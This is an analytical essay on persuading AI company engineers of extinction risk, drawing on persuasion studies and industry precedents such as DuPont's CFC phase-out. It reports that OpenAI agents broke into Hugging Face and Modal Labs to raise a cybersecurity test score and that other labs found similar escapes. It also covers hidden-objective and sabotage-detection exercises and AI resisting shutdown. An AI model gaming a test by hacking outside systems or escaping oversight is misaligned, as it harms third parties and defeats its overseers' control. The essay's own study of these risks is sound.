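Coxon's resignation made it hard to argue that he was protecting his job. He can also criticise both companies without asking anyone's permission. But he can no longer see what happens inside them, and his experience becomes less relevant with each new model. Leaving also drew attention to him personally. Lambert describes people trying to discredit Coxon with details about his account and his private life, and they could also use his short time at Anthropic against him.

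Hubinger still sees the research and can argue with the people who run the company. When he says it has no plan for superintelligence, he is describing his own field. He also took some risk by saying so just before a flotation. But he keeps his salary and position, and a sceptical listener may ask why someone who believes this still works there. He would presumably answer that he can reduce the danger from inside. Stanciuc suggests the two men may agree about the danger and differ only on whether the race justifies carrying on.

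Whether a current or former employee is the better messenger depends on the claim. A current employee is usually the better source on what the company's tests found last month. A former employee is more believable on whether staff feel free to object, because he no longer has to worry about his manager. Neither has much advantage over a well-informed outsider on the chance of extinction, since it is a forecast and the outsider can examine most of the same arguments. If a speaker can invite two people, choosing one current and one former employee would let the audience hear where they disagree.

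Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee the day after Coxon's post and shared his fears about rapid self-improvement.

Each additional insider who repeats a warning supports it less than it might seem. Lambert thinks Coxon is sincere, but he also thinks many staff at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, are out of touch and work with "a religious energy". If nine researchers formed their opinion by talking to each other, they may all have made the same mistake, and resigning wouldn't correct it. However, insiders see unreleased models weeks before anyone else, so their alarm may reflect better information. Outsiders would need access to the same models to find out whether it does.

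Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he had no obvious reason to defend Coxon's good faith. His defense should count for more than a supporter's.

### The speaker's own stakes

If the director of a safety charity concluded that the risk was tiny, she might have to tell her donors that their money was no longer needed, and she could lose her job, her friends and the cause she had built her life around. Her technical staff could often earn more at an AI company, so friendship and status may influence them more than money does. But some of the money for safety research comes from people who profit when AI companies grow. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is a major donor to AI safety work and led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

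An engineer who owns shares and a safety group that receives grants can each accuse the other of having a financial motive, but neither accusation helps determine whether an AI system would resist shutdown. Climate scientists also depend on grants, and the planet has kept warming over the decades that sceptics have accused them of alarmism.

A safety advocate can also speak against his own interest by saying publicly when a test result is reassuring or a colleague has exaggerated. An advocate who never does this has the same problem as the fishmonger, because people expect him to sound worried whatever happens. Before a talk, he could list the weakest points in his own case, a step that reduced bias in the mock-lawsuit experiment, and then tell the audience the most serious one.

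He should also disclose who pays him, what shares he or his family own and which organisations he belongs to. Casey Newton opens *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) by saying that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers can take that into account, and they won't feel deceived if they hear about it later. But they can't tell how much the relationship has influenced the column, and Newton may not know either.

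Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. On average, they suggested about $20 when this incentive was secret and about $24 when they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt the listener had been warned. Listeners allowed for the bias, but not enough.

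A speaker from a safety charity could tell an audience of engineers that he would probably lose his job if they convinced him the risk was negligible. He could then share the test data and code, and ask the most sceptical person in the room to try to reproduce the result. If she succeeds, her colleagues can hear it from someone who had no reason to want that result.

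## Choosing the format

A speaker can give the same warning to one engineer over coffee or to 200 people in a lecture hall. Either way, much of the cost is the listeners' time. An engineer on $400,000 a year earns about $200 an hour, so an hour-long talk to 100 such engineers takes about $20,000 worth of their time.

| Format | Listener's time | Rough cost per listener | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
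| One-to-one conversation | 1 hour | $500 | Randomised trials on other topics |
| Seminar for 25 | 1.5 hours | $400 | Organisers' reports of discussions |
| Public event for 180 | 1 hour | $250 | One survey before and after |
| Hands-on training for 10 | 4 hours | $1,200 | Many studies of workplace safety |
| Eight-week debate | 31 to 80 hours | $6,200 to $16,000 | One project with 22 people |

These figures include a guess at the organisers' time, from 15 minutes per listener for the public event to two hours for the training. The figure for the debate includes only the participants' hours. An accident can also change minds, but most of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to take part.

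*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers would attend a talk, which would persuade 5% of them. Only ten would agree to a private conversation, but it would persuade 30% of them. Each format would then persuade three people.

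### Deep canvassing

*Deep canvassing* is a long, non-judgmental conversation in which both sides share experiences. It began in the American gay rights movement. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested it on doorsteps in Miami, where campaigners feared a backlash against a new law protecting transgender people from discrimination.

The conversation took about ten minutes. The canvasser told the voter that she might have to vote on the law, asked for her views, and showed her a video with arguments on both sides. He then asked about a time when someone had judged her for being different, and encouraged her to see how that resembled a transgender person's experience. At the end he asked whether the conversation had changed her mind.

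The researchers had already recruited 1,825 voters for what looked like an unrelated online survey. They randomly assigned some of these voters to a conversation with a canvasser about transgender people and the rest to one about recycling. Across both groups, 501 people came to the door. The researchers needed the recycling group because people who open the door to strangers may differ from people who don't.

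Voters who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a 100-point scale than the comparison group did, and the difference lasted at least three months. The two groups did not differ in their support for the law after three days or three weeks. From the sixth week, the survey explained what "transgender" meant, and the canvassed group was then 0.36 points more supportive on a seven-point scale. Most of that gap remained at three months, even though everyone had watched an advertisement attacking such laws.

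Later trials found smaller effects. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman published three experiments with 6,869 voters. In the immigration experiment, canvassers who only made arguments didn't change attitudes, while those who also exchanged stories shifted them by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. In 2025, Erik Santoro and colleagues tried to separate the effects of listening and storytelling in ten-minute video calls. Hearing a story persuaded people. Being listened to carefully made them like the other person more but did not make them easier to persuade.

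A speaker who meets an engineer privately should therefore tell a story of his own as well as ask good questions. He might describe a time when a system he had tested failed in a way he had not imagined, and ask whether that has happened to her. Nobody has tested this approach on AI staff. The canvassers were also trying to make voters think better of a group of people, which is different from getting an engineer to accept a forecast about her own work.

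### A smelter town

The closest thing to a deep canvass of an invested audience took place in Trail, British Columbia. According to Pitchford's *The Best Way to Deliver Climate Action?*, more than 1,400 of the town's roughly 7,900 residents work at a lead and zinc smelter, and most had long seen environmental campaigns as a threat to the town.

Between February 2020 and March 2022, the environmental group Neighbours United spoke to 1,181 people in Trail and finished the script with 796. Canvassers asked residents to add their names in support of the local government committing to 100% renewable energy, and 506 did.

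The group reports a "persuasion rate" of 40.1%, which is a share of only the people who could move significantly. Of these, 264 did, which implies a total of about 658. Those 264 are 22% of everyone the canvassers spoke to and about 3% of the town. Future of Good's *Deep canvassing* wrongly gives the figure as over 40 per cent of "citizens".

Neighbours United reports no control group for the canvass. It compared residents' ratings of their support at the start and end of the same conversation. A resident may add two points out of politeness to a friendly volunteer, which would look like persuasion in a before-and-after comparison. The Miami trial dealt with this problem by questioning voters days or months later, in a survey they did not connect with the canvasser.

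In May 2023 the group asked more of the people it had canvassed in Trail and in Cranbrook, a second town, by inviting them to community discussions. It sent the invitations by email and post, and preparing the post took more than 70 hours. Nine people came. Seven had rated their support at 9 or 10 out of 10, and none had changed their mind when canvassed.

Trail's council voted unanimously on 25 April 2022 for a full transition to renewable energy by 2050, as The Energy Mix's *Heavy Industry Town in B.C. Embraces 100% Renewable Energy Transition* (2022) reports. Five hundred names probably made that vote easier in such a small town, though nobody knows how the council would have voted without them. The commitment also didn't require closing the smelter. The same residents might have responded very differently to a campaign that did.

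### Interviews with AI researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to one of two leading machine-learning conferences. About two-thirds worked only in universities and about a fifth only in industry. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, according to *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*.

Gates began by asking researchers what excited and worried them about AI, and whether it would ever be able to do every human job. Gates then presented two arguments for them to respond to. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the other was that such systems will have a reason to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers could object at any point, and about half found fault with each argument.

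When Gates contacted the interviewees five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. If that 15% is about 15 people, Gates spent four to seven hours talking for each person who acted. Few other formats have led people who build AI to report changing their behaviour.

These numbers are probably too high. There was no comparison group, and the answers relied on memory. "A lasting effect" may also mean that someone became less worried. Gates asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT came out, when only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). An engineer in late 2026 would find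 far less of the material new.

The interviews also revealed two obstacles that a lecture probably would not have. Many researchers assumed that companies, governments or somebody else was already dealing with the problem. Nearly all of those who might have worked on alignment wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. A speaker who has an hour with one engineer could prepare a research problem that suits her skills.

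### Open and hidden persuasion

Chatbots let researchers run thousands of nearly identical conversations to test whether conversation itself helps persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), discussing British political issues with an AI system shifted people's opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a message written by the same system. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. But Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that talking with an AI persuaded people little more than a single generic message did, so the advantage is not reliable.

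Knowing a lot may matter more than skill at conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and found that the AI systems were more persuasive, mainly because they supplied more information. Detailed information suits an audience of engineers, who are likely to ask for it.

Some people might try to persuade AI staff covertly, for example by slipping arguments into conversations about something else. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a similar approach on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.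 A third used only the ordinary chatbot.

Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Something other than openness may explain the difference. Economic policy probably came up rarely in ordinary use, so the first group may have read very little argument, while the second read a whole conversation of argument. The open conversation also came at the end of the eight weeks, so its effect had less time to fade. Still, hidden persuasion had almost no effect here, and AI staff who discovered it would have good reason not to trust the speaker again.

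The experiment also assigned people to the open conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies like these have not appeared in the real world. A speaker at an AI company faces the same difficulty if the people he most wants to reach don't attend.

### Seminars on research that could be misused

Life scientists have faced a similar problem with *dual-use* research, which could help people or harm them. In 2001, Australian scientists who wanted to make mice infertile added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the new strain killed even some vaccinated mice. Biologists wondered whether someone could do the same to smallpox.

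From 2004, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando used cases like this in seminars for working biologists. They held about 25 seminars at British universities, then ran more in over a dozen countries. They usually took a department's ordinary seminar slot, so the audience included people who would not have chosen a talk on weapons. They described a real experiment and, instead of lecturing, let the audience argue about whether the scientists should have done it, whether a journal should have published it and who should decide.

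The British seminars drew around 600 people. Rappert and Dando saw little sign that participants regarded biological weapons as a substantial threat, or thought that research like their own added to it. Many did not know the international treaty that bans such weapons. The participants had careers at stake, but a biologist who accepted the warning might have had to change an experiment rather than give up $10 million in shares.

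The seminars gave a good picture of what biologists thought but didn't show whether attending changed their views. Rappert and Dando were studying attitudes as much as trying to change them, and they did not compare participants with similar scientists who had not attended. AI builders have also heard far more about catastrophe than the biologists had, so just raising the subject will have less effect on them.

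The method could still work well at an AI company. A speaker could take a real incident and ask a team whether they would have run the test, what would have made them stop, and who could have overruled them. Worried engineers would hear colleagues' doubts, which they can't do in private conversations. Managers should have a separate session.

### Practising with the hazard

In 2006, Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of workplace safety training, covering nearly 21,000 workers. They compared lectures, videos and pamphlets with more active methods, such as watching an expert handle a hazard and then practising. The more active the training, the more workers learned and the fewer accidents and injuries they had. Burke and colleagues added more studies in 2011 and found that active training worked much better than less active training for severe hazards, such as fires and explosions,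 but barely better for minor ones.

However, most of these studies did not assign workers at random. In 2012, Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 randomised trials and found strong evidence that training makes workers behave more safely, but not enough evidence that it prevents injuries or illness. Training also usually covers dangers that everyone agrees are real, such as forklifts tipping over on slopes.

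An AI engineer could investigate a model that someone has deliberately made untrustworthy. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to identify it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team, which could talk to the model but had no access to its inner workings or training data, failed. Nobody reported whether the exercise changed the teams' views about the risk of catastrophe.

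A company could run a half-day exercise in which ten engineers read records of an AI agent's work, some containing sabotage, and mark the ones they think are safe. The trainer would then show them what they had missed. An engineer who marked three sabotaged records out of ten as safe would learn that she can miss sabotage, and she couldn't easily blame that on the trainer. The trainer should use sabotage that current models could plausibly attempt, because otherwise she will attribute her mistakes to his skill at tricking her.

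### An evening at Harvard

Nate Soares, whose criticism of *Pacing the Frontier* appears above, spoke at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, then the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after.

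Attendees estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. About 180 people came. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
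| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

No expert moved up, and this wasn't because they were already near 100%, since the groups had started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the argument that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. But there were only ten experts, so the 20% who moved down were two people. If one expert in five would normally move up after such an event, there would still be about an 11% chance that none of the ten would.

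Survey respondents did not report how much they had heard beforehand until the end of the event. Someone who had just found the arguments new and convincing may then have answered "a little", which would exaggerate the pattern in the table.

The event had no control group, so some of the rise might have come from thinking about the question for an hour or from wanting to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares could have randomly chosen half the audience to answer the second survey before the talk instead of after it. The event also had an alarming title, so engineers who dismiss the risk of extinction probably stayed away, and 93% of the people in the results already thought the risk should be a global priority.

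Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, and he campaigns on the issue for a living, so he gains if the event looks effective. The numbers could still be right, and the paper lists most of these weaknesses, but somebody else should run the next survey.

For AI builders, the last two rows matter most. A public event may work reasonably well for reaching a company's new sales staff but poorly for its senior researchers, who will have heard the talk before.

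### Eight weeks of debate

Experts may only need more time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't. Nine of the sceptics were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The worried group were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

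The participants spent eight weeks reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. They also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried and sceptical groups hardly converged. The worried group's median risk estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main problem.

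The superforecasters did not build AI for a living, so money can't easily explain why they kept their views. One commenter on the results thought the worried group had more reason to be biased, since people who warn of extinction can see themselves as among the most important people in history. A speaker who fails to persuade an engineer should therefore hesitate to assume that her shares are the reason.

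The debate did show where the two sides agreed and disagreed. Both expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all valuable mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They gave fairly similar chances, 40% and 30%, of some very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years.

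*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews with prominent optimists and pessimists, likewise found that disagreements about AI risk come mainly from different predictions, not different morals. Evidence can at least bear on predictions. The sceptics in the forecasting project generally distrusted long chains of theoretical argument but said they would change their estimates if AI systems demonstrated dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown.

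Even so, one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, on average. Scientists who work with their opponents on joint studies do rather better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of these scientists reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many of the scientists, unlike the forecasters, could run an experiment together and look at the result.

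A company could hold a much shorter debate. Two engineers who disagree would each spend an hour summarizing the other's position until the other accepted the summary. Each would then name a test result that would change their own estimate. They probably won't resolve their disagreement by the end of the afternoon, but they might decide to run the test.

### When the failure happens at work

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. They also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs. Sam Altman paused training in response and, according to Axios, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said on a podcast that OpenAI might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

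Altman had heard arguments about uncontrollable AI for more than ten years and had sometimes made them himself. The incident probably affected him more because those arguments had always depended on a prediction, and part of that prediction had now come true. He also couldn't dismiss the evidence as coming from an unreliable source, because it was in his own company's records. And he had to decide at once whether to keep training.

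Others changed their minds too. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in August that many people had grown far more alarmed as details came out, including that OpenAI had trained models for months while the models shared what amounted to a message board. He was himself much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier that a company shouldn't stop on its own. He quotes a letter from Senator Bernie Sanders saying that Anthropic and Meta had reviewed their own systems and reported similar escapes. Those escapes had already happened, but the companies evidently looked harder once they knew what to look for.

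The breach's effect on OpenAI's staff is harder to judge. Alex Zhao, a research scientist there, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, but he could have made that argument in June. Mowshowitz reports that in August OpenAI was deliberately slowing down and had locked down Astra, its most dangerous new model, but that Altman still planned to release it soon and did not want a long pause. By November, a version of Astra was one of the most capable publicly available models.

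Fear after a disaster also fades. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that after a flood, the number of people with flood insurance in an American community rises by about 9%, then returns to its old level within about nine years. And when a failure does little damage, people may learn the wrong lesson from it. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, people rated a manager whose space mission had escaped disaster only by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly. Some engineers may similarly take the July breach as proof that companies catch these problems in time.

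Waiting for failures is a poor plan, even if they persuade people well. The accident has to be bad enough to frighten the company but mild enough that everyone survives, and nobody can arrange that. A model that successfully hid its aims might give no small warning at all. Breaches also affect companies that never agreed to the risk, such as Hugging Face and Modal Labs, so a speaker who starts hoping for another one has lost sight of what he is trying to prevent.

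A rehearsal could provide some of the same experience without a victim. If OpenAI shared its records of the July breach, other companies could show them to their engineers an hour at a time, stopping before the point when anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. Each engineer would write down when they would have shut the agents off. If most of them chose a time after the agents had reached the internet, they would have a good reason to check their own monitors that afternoon.

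## When persuasion was enough, and when industries needed rules or substitutes

A speaker could convince every engineer at an AI company that its next model is dangerous, and the company might still release it. People in four earlier industries heard credible warnings about their own work. A group of biologists stopped some of their experiments almost at once. DuPont agreed to give up a chemical that destroys ozone only after 14 years. Chemical companies that joined a safety programme cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it. Exxon publicly cast doubt on global warming while its own scientists were forecasting it accurately.

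### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, and *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces the company's decisions over the following years.

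| Date | Outside DuPont | DuPont's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Congress and a dozen states considered restricting CFCs | Promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, and opposed limits in the meantime |
| Early 1980s | Official forecasts of ozone loss fell to 2–4% | Stopped funding research on substitutes |
| September 1986 | British scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before | Came out in favour of an international limit |
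| September 1987 | Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve production | Supported it, preferring it to stricter American rules |
| 4 March 1988 | Three senators had asked DuPont to stop making CFCs | Refused |
| 24 March 1988 | A scientific panel had just reported ozone losses of 1.7–3% over the northern hemisphere | Announced that it would stop |

Persuasion appears to have worked in the last 20 days. In his letter of 4 March, which Greenpeace quotes, DuPont's chairman said the company stood by its 1975 promise, but he wouldn't stop production yet. Then the panel reported, and its only industry member was Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist at DuPont. He and his colleague Joe Steed recommended ending CFC production almost completely, and senior managers agreed in less than a week. A DuPont official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects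 that week.

Perhaps nobody needed to, because DuPont had done most of its financial thinking two years earlier. In June 1986, Steed and McFarland had modelled continued growth in CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They advised a limit on production, and managers accepted it. The managers also knew that the two main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, and that substitutes would probably sell for five to ten times as much. Customers wouldn't pay that price while they could still buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to restrict them. For example, if DuPont went from selling 100 units of CFCs at $1 to selling 40 units of a substitute at $5, its revenue would double.

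In March 1988, DuPont expected to need at least five more years to have substitutes ready for the most important uses of CFCs, mainly refrigeration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. But in 1980 it had patented a way of making the leading candidate, as Dialogue Earth reports, so it had good reason to think it could succeed.

Money was only part of the explanation. Around 1980, DuPont already had poor profits and several possible substitutes, but it stopped researching the substitutes when forecasts of ozone loss fell. It also needed the new evidence. The threat of regulation probably mattered too. European producers could read the same published science and hope to sell the same substitutes, but their governments had not restricted aerosols as the American government had, and the producers accepted only a limit that left room for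 growth. They may also have feared that DuPont was ahead of them on substitutes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of regulation.

DuPont's 1975 promise did little by itself, because the company decided what counted as credible research and a significant threat. An AI company that promises to stop if its models become too dangerous has the same freedom unless it names the test result that would make it stop and lets somebody else judge whether its models have reached it.

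### Biologists who paused their own work

In 1971, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned him that the bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg put off the experiment.

By 1974 many more laboratories could make *recombinant DNA*, which combines DNA from different organisms. That July, Berg and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would add DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, everyone complied.

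In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to restart most of the work with precautions that matched the danger, including the use of weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of this research in the United States, made detailed precautions a condition of its grants.

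These biologists had careers at stake, and some hoped to win a Nobel Prize. But they gave up little by pausing. The pause covered a few experiments for about seven months, and they could do other research in the meantime. The people asking for it were giving up their own experiments, so nobody could accuse them of sacrificing someone else's career. They and their students would also have been the first to catch anything that escaped. Many feared that Congress would write the rules if they didn't, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they could be liable for accidents. The weakened bacteria then let them carry on with most of what they wanted to do, as substitutes did for DuPont.

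Even so, not everyone at the meeting was persuaded. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued against restrictions at Asilomar.

The organisers left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and the public had little say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. The grant conditions didn't bind private companies. Herbert Boyer, another of the letter's signers, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in April 1976, and when it listed on the stock market in 1980 his shares were worth tens of millions of dollars. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists in the 1970s could speak freely because most of them worked for public institutions, while many now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. An Anthropic engineer today also has commercial interests to protect, as Boyer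 did in 1980.

The experiments also proved safer than feared, and the rules loosened from the late 1970s. So nobody found out whether the biologists would have kept to a ten-year pause.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

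The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company could promise to reduce waste, choose its own target and grade its own progress. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox (2000) studied the programme. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* tested whether it worked, using official data from 1987 to 1996 to compare the toxic emissions of 3,606 American chemical plants with the emissions expected for each plant's size and products.

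Members had worse records than similar companies when the programme began, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster afterwards. In some analyses they improved more slowly. Companies didn't noticeably change their behaviour when they later joined or left.

Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half during those years, so a member could have pointed to large, real reductions and credited Responsible Care. Only a comparison with non-members showed the problem. King and Lenox suggest the programme may still have helped by drawing more outside attention to companies that hadn't joined.

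Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data through 2001, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent non-member plants. But membership seems to have reduced accidents by 0.7 to 3 a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies' voluntary measures will probably protect their own systems more than they protect everyone else.

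Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. There may have been a small effect that the data couldn't detect, particularly if members already had few accidents, but certification evidently didn't reduce accidents dramatically.

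King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with self-regulation among American nuclear power companies, whose association also inspects its members. The association has twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which can close reactors and did so in one of those cases. Nuclear operators that ignore the inspectors therefore risk losing their plants, a much heavier penalty than the uncomfortable meeting a chemical company risked by ignoring Responsible Care.

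### Exxon knew enough

In July 1977 a senior Exxon scientist, James Black, told the company's managers that scientists generally agreed that burning fossil fuels was the most likely way humans were changing the climate. Exxon then started its own research, which included fitting an oil tanker with instruments to measure carbon dioxide. In 1988 an internal memo recommended emphasising the uncertainty in climate science. In 1997 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than 20 years before. An advertisement in 2000 was titled "Unsettled Science".

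Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) compared the temperature forecasts Exxon's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures later observed. Depending on the method, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were accurate. On average, the scientists predicted warming of 0.20°C per decade, about as much as occurred. They also correctly rejected the idea that an ice age was coming.

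ExxonMobil disputes the accusation that it misled people, and its scientists published many of their findings in journals. We can't know from the forecasts what Raymond privately believed. He might have understood them and spoken against them anyway, or talked himself out of believing them, as the mortgage managers seem to have talked themselves out of expecting a crash. But Exxon didn't lack information, so another accurate forecast would probably have changed little.

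DuPont and Exxon both employed scientists who understood the danger and told their managers about it. DuPont's managers could act on the advice by giving up a small, barely profitable part of the business and selling the same customers a more expensive substitute. Exxon's managers would have had to shrink the whole company, with nothing comparable to sell instead. Steed and McFarland may have been good communicators, but what they asked of DuPont was also much easier to do.

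### Which conditions hold for AI

| | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Chemical pollution | Oil | Frontier AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes | Few laboratories at first | No | No | A handful in the lead, with others behind them |
| A substitute | Yes, at a higher price | Weakened bacteria | For some chemicals | Not at a similar price | None that the companies agree on |
| A binding rule for rivals | Agreed in 1987 | From 1976, for some publicly funded work | Not for the programme's codes | No limit on production | No limit on the pace of development |
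| Visible damage | The ozone hole | None | Bhopal | Slow, and long disputed | Break-ins, but no catastrophe |

Four famous cases can't prove which conditions are essential. Visible damage seems to matter less than one might expect, since the biologists paused before anyone had been hurt, while Bhopal led to a programme with no clear effect on pollution. Having a substitute looks more important, because both groups that changed course had one or could soon expect one. Compensation arguably served a similar purpose for Spanish miners by giving them something in exchange for their jobs.

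AI most resembles the CFC case in the number of companies involved. Fewer than half a dozen large producers made most CFCs, and about as many companies lead in AI. But a CFC factory was hard to copy, whereas AI customers can already switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mills notes that these can be cheaper, so the leading companies already have to work to keep their customers.

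More powerful AI has no obvious substitute. One possibility is for companies to keep selling existing models and improve the products built on them. Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that the companies should stop using their computing power to improve models, which would force a slowdown. They would still have something to sell, but investors have priced their shares for much more growth than that. Another possibility is a training method that costs more but makes models easier to control. Customers might not pay extra for it while a rival sold a cheaper, riskier model, just as they wouldn't pay for DuPont's substitutes while CFCs were on sale. In that case, a rule restricting the riskier models would have to come before the safer ones would sell.

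Some AI companies might gain from a rule. Maxwell and Briscoe advise environmentalists to look for companies that stand to profit from regulation, as DuPont did. An AI company that is unusually good at safety testing might welcome a law that made its rivals test equally well, but it would also want the law to suit its own methods. DuPont pressed for years to keep selling some substitutes that still damaged the ozone layer, though less severely, until Congress limited them.

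### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

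| What each company has agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that its models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

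The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is a sensible response to the July break-ins. The accord also improves on early Responsible Care, which had no compulsory outside check for about its first 15 years.

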